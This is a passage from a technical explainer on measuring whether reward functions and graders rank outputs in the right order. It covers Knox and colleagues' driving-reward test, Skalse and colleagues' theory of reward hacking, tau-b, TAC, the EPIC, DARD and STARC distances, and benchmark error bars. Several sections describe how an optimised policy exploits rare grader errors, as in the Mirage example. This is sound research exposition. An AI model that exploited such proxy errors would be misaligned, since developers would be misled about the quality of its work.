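One of the two remaining reward functions trained cars to cross intersections. Its returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for parking and −10.1 for a crash, so driving breaks even at 9.1/1.8, or about 5.1 successful trips per crash. With a route of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres. The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which doesn't fit this result. Its formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

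For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. LeTS-Drive's reward function, the strictest of the nine, would still score driving above parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The seven that failed the first test have no indifference point because they score even a drive that is certain to end in a crash above parking.

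The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions, and because both reward functions concern short stretches of road, mostly intersections, where collisions are more frequent per kilometre than on an open road. These two differences seem very unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

One objection is that a much heavier penalty would stop the car from learning. To require no more than one collision per 2,000 km on a 20-metre route, the intersection reward function would have to score a crash about 180,000 points below parking, instead of 9.1. An untrained car that crashes constantly would then learn to stay parked, which is the correct choice at its skill level, and would never get the practice it needs.

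Knox and colleagues reply that the reward function defines the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. A penalty that is mild enough for a beginner becomes too mild as the car improves. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or choosing the correct penalty in advance, beginning training with a smaller one, and raising it to the full value as the car improves. With the second method, the final policy is still trained on the true reward function. They didn't test either method, and they list a demonstration as future work.

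### When a proxy can never mislead

The indifference test compares policies, each of which can lead to several outcomes. A grader can rank policies wrongly even when it ranks every individual outcome correctly. In the running example, suppose one policy always produces S4, which has a grade of 3 and a score of 75. Another policy produces S3 55% of the time and S5 45% of the time, for an average grade of 2.9 and an average score of 78. The grader orders S3, S4 and S5 correctly but gives the worse policy a higher average score.

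Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this can be ruled out. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy that training actually uses. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

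$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may tie policies that the other separates. This is weak monotonicity applied to policies instead of single solutions.

The theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. On this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) A useful proxy therefore can't just ignore a few of the true reward's distinctions. If it ties two policies that the true reward separates, it must also reverse the order of another pair.

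The tie between S5 and S6 can make the score rank two policies in the wrong order. A policy that always writes S5 has an average grade of 4 and an average score of 100. A policy that writes S6 90% of the time and S4 10% of the time has a higher average grade, 4.8, but a lower average score, 97.5. To rule out every such reversal in a one-step task like this, the score has to equal the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

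The general proof relies on the same averaging. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting less if rewards are discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. If we treat the numbers $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ as the coordinates of a point, each policy is a point in space, and all points with the same expected return lie on a flat surface. Take a policy in the interior of the set and draw two such surfaces through it, one for each reward function. If the surfaces cross, there is a region between them where one return is higher than at the starting point and the other is lower. Because policies fill the space around the starting point, some policies lie in that region, and the two reward functions are hackable. They can be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide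 and both returns rise in the same direction. Since returns are linear in the coordinates, the same is then true everywhere.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best. They show the same for policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still have volume in this space.

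A finite set of policies has no volume, and useful unhackable proxies always exist for it if at least two of the policies behave differently. Gradually changing the true reward function into its opposite will produce one. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, so the reward function at the first tie has lost a distinction without reversing any pair. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, but one that counts only the attic wrongly scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

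The theorem doesn't exclude a simplified score for choosing among a dozen finished models, because that set is finite. Training lies somewhere in between, since a neural network can vary its probabilities continuously but probably can't produce every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues have no complete answer for infinite sets without volume, but they found one that allows a simplified proxy and another that doesn't.

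They conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should test the trained policy before deploying it. They also call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats all reversals alike, so a grader that reverses two policies with average grades of 2.9 and 3 counts as just as hackable as one that ranks S7 above S4. It also includes policies that training may never reach. They propose ignoring reversals between policies whose true returns differ by less than a set minimum, or weighting reversals by the probability that they come up in training.

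Comparing fewer policies also weakens the requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two, the best policy under the current proxy and a reference policy. The proxy then only has to avoid rating the first policy above the second when the first is truly worse. A later section on over-optimisation covers whether such reversals occur in real training.

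### When quality has several dimensions

So far each solution has had a single true quality. But solutions can differ in several ways at once, and experts may be able to order only some pairs. Suppose three correct programs differ in speed and memory:

| Program | Speed relative to the original | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 times | 800 MB |
| Q | 2 times | 100 MB |
| R | 2 times | 900 MB |

P is faster than R and uses less memory, and Q is as fast as R but uses less memory. P and Q can't be ranked against each other until someone decides how much extra memory a gain in speed justifies. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

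Monotonicity can then require only that P and Q each score higher than R. If the score is the speed-up minus $w$ times the memory in hundreds of megabytes, every positive $w$ puts R last. P scores $4 - 8w$ and Q scores $2 - w$, so P comes first if $w$ is below 2/7 and Q comes first if $w$ is above it. A grader with $w = 0.2$ and one with $w = 0.4$ are both monotonic, but they rank P and Q in opposite orders. A developer who counts that pair towards pairwise accuracy is testing the grader's weight against one expert's preference. It is better to leave such pairs out of the accuracy figure and report separately how the weight ranks them.

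People do agree on some trade-offs, which limits what the weights can be. A car that crashes halfway along its route has made more progress than a parked one, but nearly everyone ranks it lower, so the collision penalty must outweigh the reward for progress. For the drive in the CARLA example, the weight on collision damage is 0.00002 and would have to exceed 501. On a route ten times as long, it would have to exceed 5,001, because the car collects more points before it crashes. A reward function that ranks the two cars correctly on short trips can therefore still rank them incorrectly on longer ones.

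Rough weights are sometimes good enough. In the cleaning example, suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy never scores a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives the kitchen 1 point and the other two rooms 2. Leaving a dimension out gives it a weight of zero, which is safe only if that dimension can never outweigh the ones that remain.

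The attributes of driving are much harder to weigh against each other. Knox and colleagues list eight, including progress, collisions, fuel, obedience to the law and the passengers' experience. Some have no single unit. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, time in court or a prison sentence. They suggest converting everything to money where possible. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets it compare small reductions in the risk of death with other costs. People can still disagree about the weights, but stating them as prices lets people outside the project check them.

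A weighted sum also assumes that more of one attribute can make up for less of another. If success means arriving without a collision, extra progress can't make up for a crash, so a condition expresses this better than a weight. Where one attribute always takes priority, the others can break ties.

Even a single attribute can be hard to define. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of the route it completes. A taxi service that always stops halfway would then earn the same reward on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but they would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

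### Checking the order one problem at a time

A developer can often avoid these difficulties by requiring only the ordering that the use needs. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a system that writes many programs for a coding problem, scores them with a reward model that takes little compute, and runs a more compute-intensive hidden test suite on the highest-scoring ones until a program passes. For this use, the scores don't have to reflect a program's speed or style, rank one correct program above another, or be comparable across problems.

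The method needs only one assumption. For each problem, let $h(r)$ be the probability that a program with score $r$ passes the tests. Then

$$r_1 \le r_2 \;\Rightarrow\; h(r_1) \le h(r_2)$$

This is a weak form of monotonicity that holds on average. A higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, though individual programs may be out of order. Under this assumption, Dughmi and colleagues prove that their method's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best method that knows $h$ and the distribution of scores in advance. The factor is large, but it is the same for every problem. They also prove that without some assumption linking scores to correctness, no method can guarantee a fixed factor.

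One reward model was tested by calculating its AUROC separately for each problem, with half credit for ties. On 83 coding problems for which at least one sampled program was correct, the mean was 0.865 and the median 0.915. The model did better than chance on 96% of these problems, but its scores were useless or misleading on the other three or so. A different reward model, for competition mathematics, had a mean of 0.597 on 27 problems and beat chance on 70% of them. On the other eight or so, checking the highest-scoring answers first was no better than checking answers at random, and may have been worse. Pooling the answers to all problems would have hidden these failures. It could also have raised a grader's AUROC for giving high scores to answers to easy problems, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one problem.

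An AUROC above chance is weaker evidence than the proof requires. In the first section's invented example, high-scoring answers were correct less often than middle-scoring ones, yet the AUROC is 0.83, close to the mean for the coding problems. Dughmi and colleagues also found that the share of correct programs at each rank, averaged over all 83 coding problems, fell steadily from the highest-scoring programs to the lowest. But the average can fall steadily even if the share for some individual problems doesn't.

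Ordering mistakes do less harm here than in ordinary selection, because the hidden tests catch them. If the system had to choose among S2, S3, S4 and S7, it would test S7 first, which fails, and then S4, which passes. The reversed pair that led the developer to the wrong choice earlier would add only one extra run of the test suite.

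## Measuring how far a whole reward function departs from the right order

One reversed pair proves that a grader isn't monotonic, but it doesn't show how much of the order is wrong. Pairwise accuracy is one way to measure that, though researchers more often use Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that treats ties in the score and ties in the quality alike.

### Kendall's tau-b

Take every pair of solutions in the reference set and compare its order by score with its order by true quality. Let $P$ be the number of concordant pairs, which have the same order in both, and $Q$ the number of discordant pairs, which have opposite orders. Let $X_0$ be the number of pairs tied only in score and $Y_0$ the number tied only in quality. Then

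$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Tau-b excludes pairs that are tied in both rankings. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there are as many discordant pairs as concordant ones.

The running example has 16 concordant and 3 discordant pairs. S5 and S6 are tied only in score, and S1 and S7 are tied only in grade, so

$$\tau_b = \frac{16 - 3}{\sqrt{20 \times 20}} = 0.65$$

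Without S7 there are 14 concordant pairs, no discordant ones and one tie in score, and $\tau_b$ rises to $14/\sqrt{15 \times 14}$, or 0.97.

If there are no ties, tau-b equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so reporting both adds no information. If a grader gives 100 to everything, tau-b is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A developer should count that as a failure, not as missing data.

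Like pairwise accuracy, tau-b doesn't show which pairs a grader gets wrong. A second grader could give S7 the lowest score, tie S1 with S2, and put S4, S5 and S6 in reverse order at the top. It would also have 16 concordant pairs, 3 discordant ones and one tie of each kind, so its tau-b would be 0.65 too. It would pick S4 from all seven solutions, while the original grader would pick S5 or S6. But if the model produced only S2, S3, S4 and S7, the second grader would correctly pick S4 and the original would pick the worthless S7. Which grader is better depends on what the model produces, so tau-b alone can't determine it.

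### Comparing a reward function with a human ranking

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) apply tau-b to reward functions for agents that act over many steps. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is the tau-b between two rankings of the same recorded behaviours, one made by a person and the other based on the returns under the reward function. The human ranking takes the place of the true reward function, so nobody has to write that function down. The person also doesn't have to compare every pair of behaviours.

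The behaviours can also be lotteries between outcomes, as in Knox and colleagues' indifference test. In the paper's driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably rank it below. The other five pairs are in the right order, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because of the one discordant pair, using the reward function to choose between the two cars would put a dangerous car on the road. Without the lottery, TAC would have been 1.

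TAC evaluates a reward function together with its discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Changing $\gamma$ alone can change the order. Ten points after ten steps are worth 9.0 now if $\gamma$ is 0.99 but only 3.5 if it is 0.9, so only the second setting ranks them below an immediate 5 points.

### Reward functions that look different but agree

A measure of order should ignore changes that leave the order alone. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one such change. Another is potential-based shaping, which designers use because an agent that gets a reward only at the goal has little to learn from until it happens to arrive there. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds a term for every step from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

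$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an endless run, the potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. The return therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does.

Suppose a robot begins at Start. It can stay there or move to Middle, and from Middle it can stay or move to Goal, where it remains. The discount factor is 0.5. The plain reward function gives 1 point for reaching Goal from Middle. The shaped one adds a potential of 4 at Middle and 0 elsewhere.

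| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to Middle | 0 | 2 |
| Middle to Middle | 0 | −2 |
| Middle to Goal | 1 | −3 |
| Goal to Goal | 0 | 0 |

Every policy that begins at Start gets the same return from the plain and shaped functions, even though the shaped one gives the robot −3 for reaching Goal. Going straight to Goal returns 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the plain function and 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5 under the shaped one. Waiting at Middle forever returns 0 under the plain function and 2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 0 under the shaped one.

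This stops being true if the runs begin in different places. A robot that goes straight from Middle to Goal gets 1 from the plain function, more than the 0.5 for the run from Start. The shaped function gives it −3, less than it gives the run from Start. Muslimani and colleagues prove that no shaping can change TAC only if the two behaviours in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. Harmless shaping could therefore lower a reward function's score when the ranked recordings have different starting points.

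### Does the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent on a small grid must find food and water and cannot eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen function did better than those trained on the other.

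Participants succeeded 65% of the time with only the reward functions, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC and a plot of the two rankings. The "41%" increase in the abstract is relative, and the absolute increase was about 28 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 82% of users preferring the metric corresponds to the 9 of 11 participants who found the information in one of the TAC conditions most useful.

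The "expert" in this study was the task's own performance measure, so its ranking contained no human error. Participants also received the ranking for free, whereas a real project would have to pay someone to make it.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for a simulated lunar lander, rather than choosing between two finished functions. All of them could see the returns of both runs in each pair the expert had compared, and six also saw TAC. Agents trained on these six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The TAC group also reported a 30% lower workload.

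The standard errors are 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. With five people, a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did.

Even with TAC, participants changed the weights 44 times on average. The follow-up therefore also trains reward functions to maximise TAC directly. TAC itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, which leaves gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the paper replaces it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

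$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the return, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred run $\tau_1$ and −1 if they preferred $\tau_2$, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function switches between −1 and 1. Because the function levels off, a pair that the model orders very wrongly has almost no effect on further training. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but it would also leave a serious error largely uncorrected if the label were right.

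The usual method, cross-entropy, continues to be strongly influenced by such pairs. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, this made the effects of correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs cancel out, and the weight on progress stopped at 0.5. Soft-TAC raised the weight to 7.0, and the resulting cars lapped in 271 seconds instead of 278.

In three simpler tasks, agents trained with Soft-TAC did about as well as those trained with cross-entropy, or better, but both did much worse than agents trained on the tasks' own reward functions. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained with Soft-TAC reached an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. Validating a reward function trained this way also requires comparisons that were not used to train it.

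In the grid task, TAC gave nearly the same values with 12 runs (66 pairs when fully ranked) as with 1,200. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) needed more comparisons in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. In their system, a language model writes ten reward functions at a time and TAC selects five for training, which takes a lot of compute. A vision-language model then compares the trained cars. It agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%).

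Ma and colleagues checked whether the reward function with the higher TAC also produced the car that the vision-language model preferred. TAC predicted the preference comfortably better than chance only with about 100 comparisons or more. The system never collected more than 40, so they concede that its TAC filter probably did little. The number needed could be higher still, because they drew the comparisons for TAC from the same 400 they were trying to predict.

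### Distances from a known true reward

On a benchmark, researchers often know the true reward function and want to measure how far a learned one is from it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two give the same order. The plain and shaped functions above differ widely but rank all policies in the same order. A tiny reward function and its negative are almost equal but rank everything in opposite orders.

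Another method is to train an agent on the learned function and watch how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a bad function can pass this test. If the user prefers A to B to C but the learned function ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

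Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), trains no agent. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ with a random action and an independent random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(x)$ over random states. The standard form of the reward for a step is then

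$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Shaping changes these averages by exactly the amounts needed to cancel its effect on the first term.

For the robot's step from Middle to Goal, with each state equally likely, the plain function's average reward is 0 for leaving Goal, 1/3 for leaving Middle and 1/9 overall. The shaped function's averages are 2/3, −3 and −5/9. The canonical rewards are

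$$1 + 0.5(0) - \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.5\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 0.61$$

$$-3 + 0.5\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 3 + 0.5\left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right) = 0.61$$

The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical reward functions over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposite ones. It ignores scale because it is based on correlation. The distance between the plain and shaped functions is 0.

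Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a simulated maze and found that learned reward functions a small distance from the true reward produced agents that performed well. Two functions with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced agents with returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 produced agents with returns of −27 and −31.

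### Steps that cannot happen

The averages in EPIC include steps that the robot cannot take, such as a jump from Start to Goal. A reward function written as a formula gives sensible values for these steps, but a learned one was never trained on anything like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

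In the three-state example, suppose a learned function agrees with the plain one on all five possible steps but gives 5 points for the impossible jump. This difference could not change any robot's behaviour. Yet the EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.53 if the coverage distribution weights the five possible steps equally.

Wulfe and colleagues' measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment instead of at random. In their simulations of navigation and a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did. But its last term combines a state reachable from $s$ with one reachable from $s'$, and the step between them may still be impossible. In the three-state example, this term can still pair Start with Goal, and the distance falls only to 0.50. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such steps are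 close to possible ones in physical environments, and they found that learned reward functions were not very sensitive to the difference.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove the problem by using only steps that can occur. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, and one member uses the standard form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

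where $S'$ is a next state that the environment could produce after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, for example one that acts at random. This form also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, provided the expected reward stays the same. The method then divides each function by its size and measures the distance between the results. The function with the 5-point jump is now at distance 0 from the plain one.

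### What the distances guarantee

The guarantees concern regret, the true return that an agent loses because it follows the learned reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that for the best policy under the learned function,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true rewards. $K$ is a number large enough that, at every moment, neither the best policy under the true reward nor the best one under the learned reward takes any step more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no such $K$ exists and the theorem guarantees nothing.

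The bound is also loose. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to all 18 combinations of state, action and next state in the three-state example, $K$ must be 18. The factor multiplying $\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is then 576, so the bound is useful only when the distance is very small.

For any two policies where the learned function rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, STARC gives

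$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d$$

where $J_1$ is the true expected return, $d$ the STARC distance and $U$ a constant for the environment. The loss is a share of everything there was to gain, which is more informative than EPIC's comparison with the size of the rewards. There is a matching lower bound, which means that a large distance always comes with some pair of policies that the learned function ranks badly wrong. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions put all policies in the same order. That is stronger than the condition in the earlier theorem on hackable rewards, which also allowed one function to tie every policy.

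Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Estimated distances become unreliable in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. The shaped copy still had the smallest estimated distance and the negated reward the largest, at 1.71. A developer could use such estimates to rank several learned functions, but not to decide whether one is close enough to the true reward.

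EPIC still has the advantage of not depending on a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions for a small grid that have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but different ones if the agent sometimes slips towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. That is a useful warning if the agent might slip once deployed, but a false alarm if it will be deployed in the same grid, where every move succeeds.

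Both approaches need data or computation that may be unavailable. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most of the steps they average over are missing from the data. STARC needs repeated calculations to find its value function $V$, and these can take about as much computing as the agent training that these methods were meant to avoid.

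### Why a small average error may not help

The main objection to any check that averages errors over a collection of examples is that training changes which outputs occur. Skalse and colleagues argue that a test set can show only that a learned reward function is accurate on the test set's distribution, and optimising the function moves the agent away from that distribution. An error too rare to affect the average may be the one the policy learns to exploit.

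Suppose the true quality of programs ranges from 0 to 100, and a grader scores every program correctly except for one kind of worthless program, which it gives 101. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the reference set, the grader's average error is about 0.1 points. But a model that learns to maximise the score will write only programs of that kind, whose true quality is 0.

This can happen only if the error is rare in the reference set, the error is large enough to raise a bad output's score above that of the best good one, and the model can find and produce that output. An error that lowers the score of a bad program does no harm.

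A guarantee does exist if the reference distribution covers everything. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error and $p$ the lowest probability that the distribution gives to any output. If the learned function prefers output $c$ to the truly best output $b$, its errors on the two must together be at least as large as the difference in their true quality. These errors can add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, so

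$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, guaranteeing a regret below 5 points requires an average error below 0.005 points. For any fixed average error, a low enough $p$ makes the guarantee worthless. A language model can produce so many different answers that $p$ is practically zero.

Gleave and colleagues built a case of this kind to make their own measure fail. The reward function Mirage equals the true reward in the maze except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives more than the real goal does. An agent that acts at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert never needs to. When the coverage distribution was made up of the random agent's steps, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned function in the experiment. With the expert's steps, it was below 0.001. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of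 −30, about as bad as that of agents trained on the worst learned function.

They propose widening the coverage. When they mixed the expert's behaviour with random behaviour, the agent often got round the wall and then wandered off, and the distance rose to 0.40. They add that any method that treats the reward function as a black box, including training an agent and watching it, can only find errors on the steps it tests.

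STARC's bound covers every policy in the environment, including one that seeks out a rare state the reward function wrongly scores highly, so a small exact distance would rule this problem out. But computing the exact distance requires the true reward for every possible step. In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, which can miss a rare state just as a test set can.

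Mirage shows that a reward function can fail completely even when the measured distance is tiny. But because its designers placed the error by hand, it provides little evidence of how often learned reward functions fail this way. A developer can reduce the risk by measuring the distance again on the model's behaviour as training proceeds.

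## Resolution: the smallest difference a score can show

A grader can put every pair of solutions in the right order on average and still be of little use if the differences between its scores are too small to detect. The first section's invented grader, whose average scores rose from 50.0 for the worst programs to 50.5 for the best, had this problem. Three properties of a grader determine its resolution:

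- Granularity is the number of different values the score can take. A pass/fail test has two, and the running example's grader has 101 if it reports whole points.
- Sensitivity is how far the average score moves when true quality changes by a given amount.
- Noise is how much the score varies when nothing about the solution changes.

Developers often respond to poor resolution by adding finer grades, which only helps if granularity was the problem.

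### The smallest detectable difference

In the running example, repeated scores of the same solution have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two independent scores therefore has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2}$, or 5.7 points. If two solutions were equally good, their scores would differ by less than 1.96 times this, or 11.1 points, 95% of the time. Two single scores must therefore differ by about 11 points before a developer can claim that the solutions differ. If the grader scores each solution $k$ times and the developer compares the averages, the threshold is

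$$d = 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one score. Five gradings of each solution bring it down to 5 points, but reaching 2 points would take 31.

A true difference of exactly 11 points would pass this test only half the time, because noise shrinks the observed difference as often as it enlarges it. With single gradings, a true difference has to be about 16 points to be detected 80% of the time.

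If two solutions' true average scores are 5 points apart, a single grading of each puts them in the right order 81% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing between them, although it wouldn't support a claim that one is better.

We can use the score's sensitivity to convert these thresholds from points into differences in quality. The example's score rises by 35 points between grades 1 and 2, 15 between grades 2 and 3, and 25 between grades 3 and 4. If it rises evenly within each step, 11 points correspond to about 0.3 of a grade in the first step, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The score doesn't change between grades 4 and 5, so no number of gradings can separate S5 from S6. The next section covers such ties at the ceiling.

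Granularity matters when the steps are large compared with the noise. Rounding a score to the nearest multiple of $h$ adds an error with a standard deviation of about $h/\sqrt{12}$. In the example, rounding to whole points raises the total standard deviation only from 4 to 4.01. Rounding to tens raises it to 4.9, and rounding to multiples of 25 raises it to 8.3, so two single scores must differ by about 23 points to be distinguishable. Large steps also make repeated grading less effective, because a solution in the middle of a step gets the same rounded score nearly every time.

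A developer can estimate the noise in a score by grading identical copies of an output. Shi and colleagues' production judge gave three copies of one output scores with a standard deviation of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two single scores from this judge would have to differ by about 0.25 before the difference is unlikely to be noise. Three gradings give only a rough estimate, so it is better to grade several solutions a few times each and pool the results.

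### From solutions to systems

When a developer compares systems by their average scores on a benchmark, the choice of tasks adds noise of its own. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all the questions the benchmark could have contained. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and there are $n$ questions, the standard error of the average is

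$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}}$$

For pass/fail questions, this is the standard error used earlier for pairwise accuracy, so a system that solves half of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points.

Two systems that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Let $r$ be the correlation between their scores across questions. The standard error of the difference is

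$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by 29%, as much as doubling the number of questions would.

Many benchmarks contain related questions, which give a less precise score than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The score was only about as precise as one from 1,030 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same correction increased the standard error by just 10%.

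An invented comparison in the paper shows how much these corrections can change a conclusion. A model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and by 2.7 points on MGSM (250 maths problems, each in ten languages), while Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH (5,000 problems). Only Galleon's lead on MATH is larger than its 95% margin, even though Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks. The margin is 4.1 points on HumanEval and 3.4 points on MGSM when the analysis groups translations of the same problem. Treating the 2,500 translated questions as independent would reduce the MGSM margin to 2.0 points and make Dreadnought's lead there look significant.

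### Noise from the model's own answers

A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If it answers each question $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of success on a question, which varies from question to question, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance of its answers to a single question. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 for a single answer. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

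Miller advises against trying to remove this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In the same example, with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every chance of success becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples to 1/4, the same as the original total variance for single answers. The total is therefore no lower, and averaging more answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

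In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much noise comes from the models' answers and how much from the choice of questions, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the answers usually contributed more noise. Averaging several answers therefore helps most when combined with pairing. For models that solve about half the problems in HumanEval, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without either method. Either method alone reduces it to 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

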